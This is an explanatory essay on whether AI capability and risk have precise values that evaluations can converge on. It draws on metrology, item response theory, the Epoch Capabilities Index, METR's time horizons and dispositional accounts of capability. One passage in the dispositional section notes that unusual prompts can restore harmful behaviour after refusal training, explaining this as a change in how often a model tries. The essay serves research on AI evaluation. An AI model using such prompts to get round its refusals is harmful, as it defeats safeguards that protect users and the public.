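# Do AI capability and AI risk have precise values that evaluations can converge on?

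## What it would mean for a capability or a risk to have a precise value

AI evaluation is organised testing to find out what an AI system can do and how much harm could come of it. OpenAI's 2026 announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems; 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract puzzles; and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, where a model has to operate a desktop computer.

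This is unsurprising, since the three benchmarks (a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) cover different work. The problem arises when developers and regulators want to know how capable or how dangerous the model is overall. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference with participants from eleven countries, points out that decisions to build and release models rest on risk assessments. It calls for better metrology, the science of measurement, so that the measurements behind those assessments become "precise and repeatable". Better instruments can help, but even a perfect one cannot find a definite value for a capability or risk that doesn't have one.

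### Four questions in one

The question "Does capability have a precise value?" can be read in at least four ways, and people who seem to disagree are sometimes answering different questions.

The first question is whether the property exists. Bradburn, Cartwright and Fuller (2016), writing about measurement concepts in general, contrast realism with nominalism. A realist about "hospital quality" thinks the phrase refers to something hospitals really have, whether or not anyone measures it, while a nominalist thinks it is a convenient label for several different facts. The same choice arises for "reasoning ability" in an AI system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid for an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in the results.

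A property can exist without being a quantity. One grief can be worse than another, for example, but it doesn't follow that grief has units. Joel Michell argues that psychologists assume the attributes they study have quantitative structure (roughly, that differences come in amounts one can add and compare) and have never seriously tested the assumption. Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh replied that the field's statistical models test it indirectly, because they assume the attribute is a quantity and can fail to fit people's answers.

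Even if the property exists and is a quantity, it may not have a precise value, because nobody has said exactly which quantity they mean. Its value would then be a range rather than a point.

A property could meet all of these conditions and evaluations could still measure it wrongly. A steel bar has a more or less precise length, but a ruler with a worn end will give the wrong length every time. Similarly, if test questions have leaked into a model's training data, the model's score can be consistent across repeated tests and still be wrong.

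A repeatable score is not, by itself, evidence that the score measures a real property. For example, two clerks who separately add a person's shoe size and house number will get the same exact sum, even though it doesn't measure anything.

### Measurands and true values

Metrologists have the best-developed vocabulary for discussing whether a quantity has a precise value. Their two standard reference works are the International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM) and the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement (GUM), both published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which eight international organisations run together. The central term is *measurand*, the quantity that someone intends to measure. The idea needs its own term because people describe a measurand before they measure it, and their descriptions leave details out.

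A room with a radiator at one end and a draughty window at the other has no single temperature until someone decides what "the temperature of the room" means. A thermometer by the radiator might read 24 °C and one by the window 17 °C, with both working perfectly. Better thermometers or repeated readings would not bring the two numbers together, because each thermometer correctly measures a different part of the room. The average over all the air at noon has a value to within a small fraction of a degree, and the temperature at head height in the armchair has a different value that is about as exact.

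JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), the core text of the GUM, illustrates this with the thickness of a sheet of material. A micrometer would give slightly different thicknesses at different spots, and each would be a true thickness of the sheet because the definition doesn't specify a spot. The VIM calls the resulting uncertainty *definitional uncertainty*, the part of measurement uncertainty that comes from the limited detail in the measurand's definition. JCGM treats it as the smallest uncertainty that any measurement of that measurand can achieve in practice, and only a more complete definition can reduce it. Without one, JCGM warns, different laboratories may disagree about what is ostensibly the same quantity even though none of them has made a mistake.

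This changes what a "true value" is. The VIM's entry on the term, JCGM's *true quantity value*, defines it as a value consistent with the definition of the quantity. In what the entry calls the Error Approach, a quantity has exactly one true value, though nobody can know it. In the Uncertainty Approach, a quantity has a set of true values because its definition is always incomplete, except that a fundamental physical constant is considered to have only one. Electropedia's *true value (of a quantity)* (2001), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary, therefore recommends writing "a" true value rather than "the" true value.

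A complete description of any measurand would take an infinite amount of information, as JCGM concedes, so showing that AI capability lacks a perfectly precise value would not distinguish it from the length of a table leg. The size of the imprecision matters only relative to the accuracy people need. The length of a one-metre steel bar can be given to the millimetre without mentioning temperature, but not to the micrometre, because steel expands by roughly a hundredth of a millimetre per metre for each degree. Where definitional uncertainty is negligible beside the other sources of doubt, JCGM calls the value "essentially unique". JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), the current introduction to the GUM, accordingly speaks of estimating "the" true value and of uncertainty as the doubt about it that remains after measuring. That wording is harmless for steel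 bars, but using it for AI capability assumes that capability has an essentially unique value, which is the point at issue.

To define an AI capability as tightly as the bar, an evaluator would have to specify both the system and the test conditions. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ask for the system's version, its architecture where known, and whether anyone has fine-tuned it, along with background conditions such as its settings, tools and computing budget. They also warn against confusing a criterion, such as correctness, with the metric used to measure it. The description of the system should also cover any scaffold, the surrounding software through which a model searches, uses tools and recovers from errors, because part of the score is due to it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, notes that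 scores on tests of multi-step tasks usually come from a model and a scaffold working together.

An evaluator can always define the measurand tightly, for example as the share of these 1,140 programming tasks that this version of the model completes under these settings. That leaves almost no definitional uncertainty, but hardly anyone wants to know that particular share, just as a buyer could define the thickness of the sheet as its thickness at the top left corner and learn little of use. Whether a score defined this way still measures what it is named for is the problem of construct validity. Where a phenomenon varies with some condition, JCGM also lets the measurand be the whole set of quantities that describes the variation instead of a single number, which for the room would be a map of temperatures.

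Risk is roughly the likelihood of a harm together with its severity, and it must be specified in at least as much detail as capability. The specification has to include who is harmed, over what period, and with what defences in place, because changing any of these changes the quantity being measured.

### What more questions can and cannot fix

The difference between too little data and too little definition shows up clearly in numbers. Suppose a model answers 70 out of 100 questions correctly, and the questions are a random draw from a large pool. The 70% is then an estimate of its success rate on the whole pool. The standard error, which is the typical size of the miss, is

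√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.046,

or about 4.6 percentage points. Another hundred questions could easily have produced 66% or 75%. With 10,000 questions the same formula gives 0.0046, about 0.46 points. A hundred times as many questions buys a tenfold smaller error, and an evaluator with enough patience can make it as small as they like.

Now suppose the skill is medical knowledge, and two definitions of it are equally defensible. Under the first, a model knows an answer if it can pick it out of a list, and under the second, it must produce the answer unaided. The model's success rate is 70% under the first definition and 55% under the second. With separate draws of 100 questions for each, the standard error of the 15-point gap is about 6.8 points, and a cautious statistician might still suspect chance. With 10,000 questions each, the standard error is about 0.68 points, and chance is no longer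 a plausible explanation. The extra data confirms the gap but doesn't close it.

Sampling error and uncertainty about the definition can be combined into a single figure. Metrologists combine independent uncertainties by adding their squares and taking the square root. If two equally good definitions give scores of 55% and 70%, each score is 7.5 points from the midpoint, so the total uncertainty is the square root of (sampling error² + 7.5²). That is about 9 points with 100 questions and about 7.5 with either 10,000 or a million. It is debatable whether averaging two definitions makes sense, and it may be more honest to report "55% or 70%, depending on the definition", but in either case adding questions doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the definition.

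The percentages here are invented, but the situation occurs with real benchmarks. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter describes BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark with a "complete" and an "instruct" version. The two versions differ only in the format of the request, yet the same model gets different scores on them because the format changes which capability is tested.

The leaked questions in the earlier example also cause an error that more data doesn't fix. But if the evaluator finds the leak, they can correct towards the score the model would have got on fresh questions, whereas there is no correct score to settle a choice between two defensible definitions. The two cases can look identical from outside. If one laboratory reports 70% and another reports 55%, a reader can't tell from the figures alone whether someone has made a mistake or both are right about different things.

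### Scales

Even a value with no vagueness may carry less information than its digits suggest. In 1946 the psychophysicist S. S. Stevens classified scales by how much one can change their numbers without losing information, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his classification has met with general approval. On an *ordinal* scale, only the order has meaning. The Mohs scale, for example, ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by hardness, but the step from 3 to 4 need not match the step from 9 to 10, and any other numbers in the same order would work as well. On an *interval* scale, the sizes of the gaps also have meaning. On a *ratio* scale, multiples have meaning too, because zero means none of the quantity being measured.

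The ratio between two temperatures depends on where the scale puts its zero. In Celsius, 60 degrees is twice 30 degrees. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 140 and 86 degrees, a ratio of about 1.6, and in kelvins, which start from absolute zero, they are 333 and 303, a ratio of 1.1. Ratios between temperature differences are the same on all three scales. The step from 30 to 60 °C is double the step from 15 to 30 °C, and in Fahrenheit it is still double, 54 degrees against 27. Celsius and Fahrenheit are therefore interval scales, and the Kelvin scale is a ratio scale.

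Exam marks are a ratio scale for counting right answers, so 80 is twice 40, but a student who scores 80 doesn't necessarily know twice as much as one who scores 40. Suppose three students score 40, 60 and 80. If the examiner had replaced some of the hardest questions with moderately difficult ones, the same students might have scored 40, 75 and 85 on the same morning. Their order would be the same, but the gaps between them would be different. Model scores have the same limitation. OpenAI reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model's score is about a tenth higher, but concluding that it is a tenth more capable with computers requires a scale on which "a tenth more" capable has a meaning.

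Even ranking AI systems by capability requires certain conditions to hold. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, draws on a mathematical theory in which numbers represent capability only if the relation "is at least as capable as" among AI systems behaves like "is at least as large as" among numbers. If A is at least as capable as B, and B as C, then A must be at least as capable as C. Perrier also thinks that what counts as AI capability depends on the operations and scales that evaluators choose, so their choices partly determine the answer before any testing begins.

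### Two senses of convergence

Estimates converge *as data grow* when repeating one procedure brings them closer to a single number. In the worked example, the estimates under each definition did this separately. Averages from almost any stable procedure converge this way, so convergence reveals little about what the procedure measures. Convergence is also not guaranteed when "more data" means finer detail. The measured length of a coastline keeps growing as more detailed maps show more inlets, until someone fixes the length of the ruler.

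Estimates converge *across methods* when procedures that work in different ways give the same value. A mercury thermometer depends on the expansion of a liquid, and a constant-volume gas thermometer does not. If they agree, the natural explanation is that both respond to the same fact about the room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this kind of agreement among the main arguments for realism about measurement. It is much better evidence of a real value than repeating one method, but it can still mislead. Two AI benchmarks may agree on a figure that is too high because both sets of questions leaked into the training data. Disagreement doesn't prove that there is no value to find, since the two methods may be measuring different quantities, like micrometers at different spots on the sheet.

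A vague quantity can become precise, as temperature did. In the philosopher Hasok Chang's account, people began with a rough and ambiguous ordering of things from hot to cold. Thermoscopes, which show a change in warmth without putting a number on it, and later thermometers made the concept more exact, and people then used the sharper concept to build better instruments. This progress required revising the concept along with the instruments, and taking more readings from the first thermoscope would not have achieved it. One fair way to frame the dispute about AI is to ask whether capability today is more like temperature in the age of the thermoscope or more like hospital quality.

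### Four views of a capability score

Researchers and philosophers have given four main accounts of what a measurement of AI capability is. In the first, benchmark scores are noisy readings of a real underlying quantity, which statistical methods such as item response theory can recover from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In the second, a capability is a disposition, like the fragility of a glass, and has a value only under stated conditions. In the third, scores rank models but don't show how far apart the models are. In the fourth, a measurement is valid only for a particular use, so the same score can be good evidence for one decision and poor evidence for another.

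## The view that benchmark scores estimate a real underlying quantity

A realist about AI capability thinks that a model has a definite level of ability and that this level partly causes its scores. Luck also affects each score, for example when a question is ambiguous or a prompt happens to suit the model. The ability is a *latent variable*, a quantity that researchers can't observe directly and instead infer from the pattern of scores. If the realist is right, averaging over enough tests should reduce the effect of luck, and the estimates should converge on the model's true level of ability.

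Most people already talk about AI in roughly this way. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) points out that users and policymakers care whether a system can do mathematics, rather than how it does on any particular mathematics benchmark, because that ability determines whether it can file their taxes or teach their children. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives a more technical definition of a capability as a latent property that explains and predicts success across tasks, where having more of it never makes success less likely.

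### Item response theory

Educational testers had to compare students who took exams of different difficulty long before AI researchers faced the same problem. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that handles this by estimating the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together, from which questions each student answered correctly.

In the simplest version, each test-taker has an ability A and each question a difficulty D, both positive numbers, and the odds of a right answer are A divided by D. (Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so odds of 3 to 1 mean a 75% chance.) If p is the probability of a right answer, then

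p / (1 − p) = A / D.

Taking natural logarithms turns the ratio into a difference. With θ for ln A and b for ln D,

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − b,

and solving for p gives

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))) = σ(θ − b).

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. When a test-taker's ability equals a question's difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. It is 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, 88% when it is two units above, and 27% when it is one unit below. This is called the one-parameter model because each question has only one parameter, its difficulty.

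Under this equation, when two AI models attempt the same question, the difference between their log-odds of answering correctly equals the difference between their abilities, because the question's difficulty cancels out. Easy and hard questions should therefore yield the same estimate of the gap between the two models, apart from chance. Realists like this result because, if the equation is true, the gap is a fact about the models and doesn't depend on who wrote the test.

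Real questions also differ in how sharply they separate strong test-takers from weak ones. A muddled question trips up some strong models and lets some weak ones through. The two-parameter model covers this with a slope a for each question:

p = σ(a(θ − b)).

With a slope of 1, a model whose ability is one unit above a question's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and with a slope of 3 it succeeds 95% of the time. As the slope grows, the curve approaches a step, where all models below the difficulty fail and all models above it pass. Kearns uses a version with a floor for guessing, since a model that guesses at random gets about a quarter of four-option questions right.

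Most AI developers publish only a model's average score on a benchmark, not its results on each question. Kearns shows that the same curve can describe an average score if all the questions are equally hard, because a model that answers each one correctly with probability p will, on average, get a share p of them right. Questions are never equally hard, and a mix of easy and hard ones makes the average rise more slowly with ability, but a curve with a lower slope can account for much of this effect.

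### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used this approach to put many AI models on one scale. The research group Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its equation is the two-parameter model with benchmarks in place of questions:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)).

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

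Inverting the equation turns scores into distances. Suppose one model scores 88% on a benchmark with a slope of 1 and another scores 27%. The log-odds of 88% are ln(0.88 / 0.12), or about 2, and those of 27% are ln(0.27 / 0.73), or about −1. The stronger model is therefore about 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty and the weaker one about 1 unit below it, which puts them about 3 units apart. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.5, the same scores would put them about 6 units apart. The calculation therefore requires the slope, but nobody knows the slopes or the difficulties in advance.

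Ho and colleagues estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then uses the equation to predict each score and adjusts all the numbers to minimize the sum of the squared prediction errors. A small penalty discourages extreme values. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks, which makes it possible to compare two models that were never given the same test. The fit therefore leaves out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

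Even with perfect data, researchers would have to choose the scale's zero point and unit. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, because only the differences between them matter. Neither does doubling all the slopes while halving all the capabilities and difficulties. Ho and colleagues set the zero point and unit by giving WinoGrande, a benchmark of commonsense language puzzles, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the current index instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

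The scale's zero and unit size are conventions, as they are in Celsius, so a model at 150 isn't 15% more capable than one at 130. But Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150, though this depends on having chosen the right curve to link capability to benchmark scores.

Epoch AI compares two benchmarks that are equally difficult but have different slopes, WeirdML (0.08) and ARC-AGI (0.21). A model has to gain about 35 ECI points to go from an expected 20% to an expected 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models near its own difficulty, while WeirdML is informative over a wider range. The current method is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each model, and Epoch AI reports the average with a 90% interval. The two anchor models have no interval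 because their values are fixed by definition.

The fit does not use release dates or computing power. Ho and colleagues still found that the capability of the leading models had grown by about 0.55 of the original units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

### METR's time horizon

Epoch AI infers a benchmark's difficulty from how badly AI models do on it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) instead measures difficulty by how long tasks take people. The paper comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Its measure, the *time horizon*, is the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI agent succeeds at a stated rate.

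The researchers began by timing skilled professionals, who made more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. The 170 tasks, mostly in software, take people from 1 second to 30 hours. For example, picking a shell script out of four file names takes about 3 seconds, and speeding up a program for testing trading strategies takes about 8 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For 21 tasks with no human attempts, the researchers estimated the time themselves.

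AI agents then tried each task about eight times. Every attempt counts as a success or a failure, and where a task has a graded score, the pass mark represents human performance. For each agent, the researchers then fitted a logistic curve,

p = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where t is the length of the task and h and β are numbers chosen to match the agent's results. If t equals h, the predicted success rate is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. This is the two-parameter model again, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty, except that the slope β describes the agent instead of the question.

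Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length. A 4-hour task is two doublings above the horizon, so the predicted success rate is σ(−1.2), or about 23%. At the 80% horizon, the odds of success are 4 to 1, so the log-odds are ln 4, or about 1.39. That point is 1.39 / 0.6, or about 2.3, doublings below the 50% horizon, which gives an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes. This agent is fairly typical, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons between four and six times shorter than 50% horizons.

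According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time people need for a task, not the time the agent works alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the agent has an even chance on every two-hour task. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human time is evidently an incomplete guide to how hard a task is for an AI system, and the fitted curve has to treat the remaining differences as noise.

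In the original study, the horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025, doubling roughly every seven months. METR has since expanded the set to 228 tasks and revised its estimates, and it considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with those tasks.

### How much one number explains

This arithmetic doesn't prove that capability exists, because a program will fit a C_m to any table of numbers, even unrelated ones. The realist needs evidence that the scores behave as they would if most of them reflected one quantity.

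One piece of evidence for this view is that models good at one thing tend to be good at others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people's scores on quite different mental tests all correlate positively, and he proposed a single "general intelligence" to explain it. AI benchmarks show the same pattern. Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings of models on different benchmarks (1 would mean identical rankings). The median is 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 for pairs in different fields.

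*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed a July 2026 snapshot of one public leaderboard. The main sample has 96 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or multi-step tool use, and the others cover areas such as academic knowledge, scientific coding and following instructions. Scores on every pair of benchmarks correlate positively, with an average correlation of 0.79.

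Researchers often summarise such a table with its first principal component, the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation among models. In Zhu's sample it captures 79.4%. Zhu also ran a parallel analysis, which compares the real data with random numbers in a table of the same shape, and only one factor explained more variation than chance would produce. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar result for 156 models on ten benchmarks, with a single factor accounting for 75% of the variation. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gives the usual figure for human test-takers as between 40% and 60%.

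The share depends a good deal on which benchmarks and models are included. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that the first component explains only about half of the variation in the larger, less complete dataset behind the ECI, where many missing scores were estimated. Even there, no other component clearly explains more than it would in random data.

Prediction is a harder test than summary, because a number can summarize old scores without predicting new ones. Zhu hid one professional-work benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation in the hidden ones. Three factors explained 81%, so a single number misses something, but not much. The first of the three factors explained only 11% on its own, which is awkward for realists. The simple average predicted far better,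 so "factor 1" in a factor analysis isn't necessarily the general ability.

Other groups have predicted missing scores in much larger tables. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes an 84-by-133 table of public scores in which two underlying dimensions account for the dominant variation, and a handful of known scores is enough to recover much of a model's record. The method is unreliable for a model whose pattern of scores is unlike any other in the table. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) covers AI agents and uses 54 benchmark measures. Its researchers hid half of each agent's scores, predicted them from the rest, and report that one benchmark's scores can predict another's to within 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1.

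The ECI is also robust to the choice of benchmarks. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random and refitted the model 100 times, the median estimate of yearly progress was 0.54 units, compared with 0.55 for the full set, and 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64.

They also split recent benchmarks by whether AI companies advertise the results. If companies were training narrowly for the advertised tests, models should look much more capable on those. The models looked 0.12 units more capable, a gap that random splits of the benchmarks could easily produce. This is some of the better evidence for the realist, because developers have different reasons to care about the two sets of tests.

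Finally, the two measures described above are correlated. Ho and colleagues took models that had both a capability estimate and a time horizon, fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of them, and tested it on the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variation in log horizons. Individual benchmarks explained less of it, with a median of 62% among the 18 that had enough data. On the fitted line, the 0.55 units of capability that leading models gain in a year correspond to a time horizon about 7.6 times as long.

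The match is impressive because the two methods rate difficulty from different data, one using AI scores and the other using human working times. But it is less impressive given that almost everything about AI models has risen since 2019, since two quantities that rise together will correlate even if they have nothing else in common.

### Whether the general factor causes anything

The main objection to realism is that these correlations are real but no single ability causes them. Krakauer borrows a distinction between *psychometric g* and *psychological g* from research on human intelligence. Psychometric g is a statistical regularity, the first component of a set of test scores. Psychological g is a single mental capacity that explains why the scores correlate. Psychometric g can exist without psychological g, as an index that summarises a system without causing anything in it.

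The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued against Spearman in 1916 that test scores can correlate without a single general ability causing them. Suppose AI models have 100 independent skills, and each test adds up a model's levels on 60 of them, chosen at random. Two tests will share about 36 skills, so their scores will correlate at about 36 / 60, or 0.6. With ten such tests, the first principal component will capture about (1 + 9 × 0.6) / 10, or 64%, of the variation. A researcher would report a strong general factor, although the only general thing about these models is the sum of their skills, which has no effect beyond those of the separate skills.

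An even simpler alternative explanation for correlated AI benchmark scores is that models get better at everything with each generation. Height, vocabulary and arithmetic correlate strongly among children aged 4 to 14 because all three increase with age, and nobody concludes that they are one trait. Epoch AI warns that correlations between benchmarks will be inflated when the models tested span a wide range of release dates.

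Several researchers have tried to remove this trend. In Zhu's data, the main factor closely follows release date. Removing the part of each score that release date predicts lowers the factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the sample is so small that the true effect could be anything from a slight rise to a fall of about 33 percentage points. Kearns controlled for model size, using 4,395 models and 19 sets of reasoning tasks, and the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Krakauer compared models from the same period on four benchmarks. The first component's share was 92% for models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% for those from late 2024 onwards, when developers began to specialise in reasoning. If that difference held up, it would seriously weaken the case for realism, but the later group contains only four models.

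Kearns concludes that the dominant factor is mostly a stand-in for model size, but one of the thesis's comparisons makes this less certain. An analysis that left size out but rescaled the scores along the logistic curve also split the dominant factor into three, which accounted for 41%, 37% and 14% of the common variation. The analysis that included size produced almost the same split. In Zhu's data, a similar rescaling instead raised the main factor's share to about 92%.

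A realist also has a fair answer to the objection that scores track model size and release date. Bigger and newer models may score higher because size and better training raise a real ability. Water in a kettle gets hotter the longer the kettle is on, but it still has a real temperature. The correlation with date does, however, undermine the inference that scores that rise together all measure a single ability.

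Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, and all a developer can do is raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one, but they pay to develop all of them because customers want them all.

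There is some evidence for both. Early language models, trained only to predict the next word of fairly unselected web text, beat specialised systems on many language tasks at once, which fits the deep world. AlphaGo, by contrast, was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. The ECI data also contain a faint second component, which Epoch AI calls "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models score highest on it. These models are good at multi-step computer tasks and relatively weak at vision and mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and the resulting improvement apparently didn't carry over to advanced mathematics by itself.

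The realist's best reply is still that benchmark scores keep predicting other results. The average score on eleven benchmarks predicts the score on a twelfth with different questions, written by different people, and an index built from benchmark scores tracks the length of the software tasks an agent can finish. The realist argues that this would be strange if the scores didn't reflect something real. The reply works against the view that capability scores are arbitrary, but it works less well against Thomson, because in the 100-skill example the average of nine tests would explain about 56% of the variation in a tenth even though there is no general ability.

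To tell the two worlds apart, researchers would have to do more than predict scores on one familiar benchmark from scores on others. Epoch AI suggests finding an uncontaminated test of something unusual and checking whether scores on it track the general factor, though it is hard to know what is unusual for a model whose training data are secret. Kearns's thesis makes no causal claim about its factors, but Kearns suggests disrupting the circuits inside a model that seem to produce an ability and checking which scores change.

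If one ability lies behind the scores, each new benchmark is another measurement of the same quantity, and the uncertainty intervals around a model's ECI should shrink towards its true level. If there are many abilities, the estimates will still settle, but on an average that depends on the mix of tests. In Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, for instance, a model can have an index of 160 on mathematics benchmarks and 155 overall, and adding more mathematics benchmarks to the general collection would raise the 155. Ho and colleagues say that a single number cannot fully capture what a model can do. They also point out that splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty roughly doubles its weight in the index, even though the models have answered no new questions.

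## The view that a capability is a disposition, with a value only under stated conditions

Some researchers think a capability is a *disposition*, a property defined by what a thing would do under given conditions. A wine glass is fragile even if it never leaves the cupboard, because it would break if hit hard enough. These researchers think it is a mistake to look for a single hidden amount of ability, as an index such as the ECI does. *Extended Intelligence* (2022), which treats intelligence itself as a disposition, draws on the philosopher Jennifer McKitrick's rules of thumb for recognising one. A disposition has a characteristic outcome, such as breaking, and specific circumstances that trigger it, such as a blow.

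For an AI model, the circumstances include the wording of the request, the tools the model can use and the amount of computation it can use. Choosing these to bring out a model's best performance is called *elicitation*. If capabilities are dispositions, "How good is this model at programming?" is incomplete in the same way as "How much sugar dissolves in a litre of water?", which has a precise answer once the temperature is specified.

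### What it means for a model to "try"

Philosophers have long analysed the claim that a person can do something as meaning that they would do it if they tried. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), Harding and Sharadin adapt this to AI, proposing that a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried".

Harding and Sharadin need the conditional because results alone can overstate or understate a capability. In their running example, Kevin sorts Ming vases from forgeries. He might get one vase right by luck, or get several wrong in a badly lit room despite having the skill. If he gets every vase right because he has seen them all before, labels included, he has a good memory for vases but may not be able to spot forgeries. Similarly, they cite research showing that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect questions,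 so its correct answers were poor evidence that it could reason about causes.

A model counts here as "trying" to do X when aiming at X is the best explanation of its output, whether or not the model wants anything. In Harding and Sharadin's test for this, the output should change when an evaluator changes the input in a way that matters for X, and stay the same when the change doesn't matter for X.

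Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, it should answer 58 when 23 is changed to 24, and it should still answer 57 when asked for "the sum of 23 and 34". If the prompt also tells the model to answer 57 to every question, its answer to 23 + 34 is still correct, but it stays at 57 when 23 is changed to 24, so the model isn't adding. A model that answers 56 to 23 + 34, and whose answers rise and fall with the numbers, is trying to add but getting it wrong.

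Under the full definition, a model can do X if its attempts at X reliably succeed under at least one set of background conditions. An evaluator tests the model under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that weren't attempts, and measures the success rate among the rest. If a model refuses 120 of 200 chemistry questions and answers 72 of the other 80 correctly, its plain score is 36%, but its success rate among attempts is 90%, which is the figure relevant to its ability. Harding and Sharadin are more cautious about relying on this rate when a model attempts only a narrow range of the questions, since those may be the easy ones.

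Harding and Sharadin count only the mathematical function at the core of a language model as the model. They treat the rest of the system, including the prompt, as background conditions, so the list of conditions is long. The function takes a list of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score. Other software has to cut the text into tokens and then pick each new token from the scores, with some chosen amount of randomness. Developers often add hidden instructions, content filters, and tools such as a program that runs code the model writes.

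Proponents of this view also think that a fair comparison tests each model under the conditions in which it does best, even if those conditions differ between models, because a prompt that suits one model can hamper another. Similarly, if a vase expert can spot forgeries only while humming, a fair test allows humming.

This analysis gives a good explanation of why an unusual prompt can often bring back harmful behaviour after developers have trained a model to refuse harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that the training mostly changes how often the model tries, and leaves its chance of success when it does try about the same.

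The analysis has a problem if the training works so well that no prompt ever leads the model to try. Such a model seems to have lost the ability, yet "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true of it. Harding and Sharadin mention a possible repair, and in a footnote they doubt that the conditional has a determinate truth value in this case. If they are right, then for some capabilities even the question of whether a model has them has no definite answer, however good the test.

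### Capability as a curve

Harding and Sharadin's definition gives a yes or a no. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, want to measure how much of a disposition a system has, and they write it as a conditional probability:

p(v | π, θ).

Here v is the behaviour of interest, such as a correct answer. π stands for the features of the situation that affect the behaviour, and θ for the properties of the system. To measure the disposition, an evaluator keeps the system fixed, varies π, and records how the probability of v changes. The result is a curve, or a surface if several features vary.

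Their main illustration is arithmetic. They suggest an experiment that varies the number of steps in a calculation, the number of digits, and how much carrying it requires. They report no measurements, but invented numbers show what the curve adds to an average score. Suppose a test has equal numbers of 2-digit, 6-digit and 10-digit sums. Model A gets 100%, 100% and 10% of them right, and Model B gets 85%, 70% and 55%. Both average 70%, but someone adding 5-digit figures should choose A, while someone adding 10-digit figures should choose B and check the results.

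Voudouris and colleagues compare a benchmark average to measuring the temperature of a cup of tea with an odd set of indicators. Someone dips in several glass tubes of unknown liquids, each with one mark on it, then a piece of chocolate, then two people's hands. An indicator responds if the liquid passes its mark, the chocolate melts or the person flinches. Five of the eight respond, so the tea's temperature is recorded as 62.5%. Hotter tea would tend to score higher, but a different set of indicators would give a different figure for the same tea, and the method could not measure temperatures above the highest one at which an indicator responds. They think a score of 62.5% on MATH, a benchmark of 12,500 competition problems, is about as informative about mathematical ability as this figure is about temperature.

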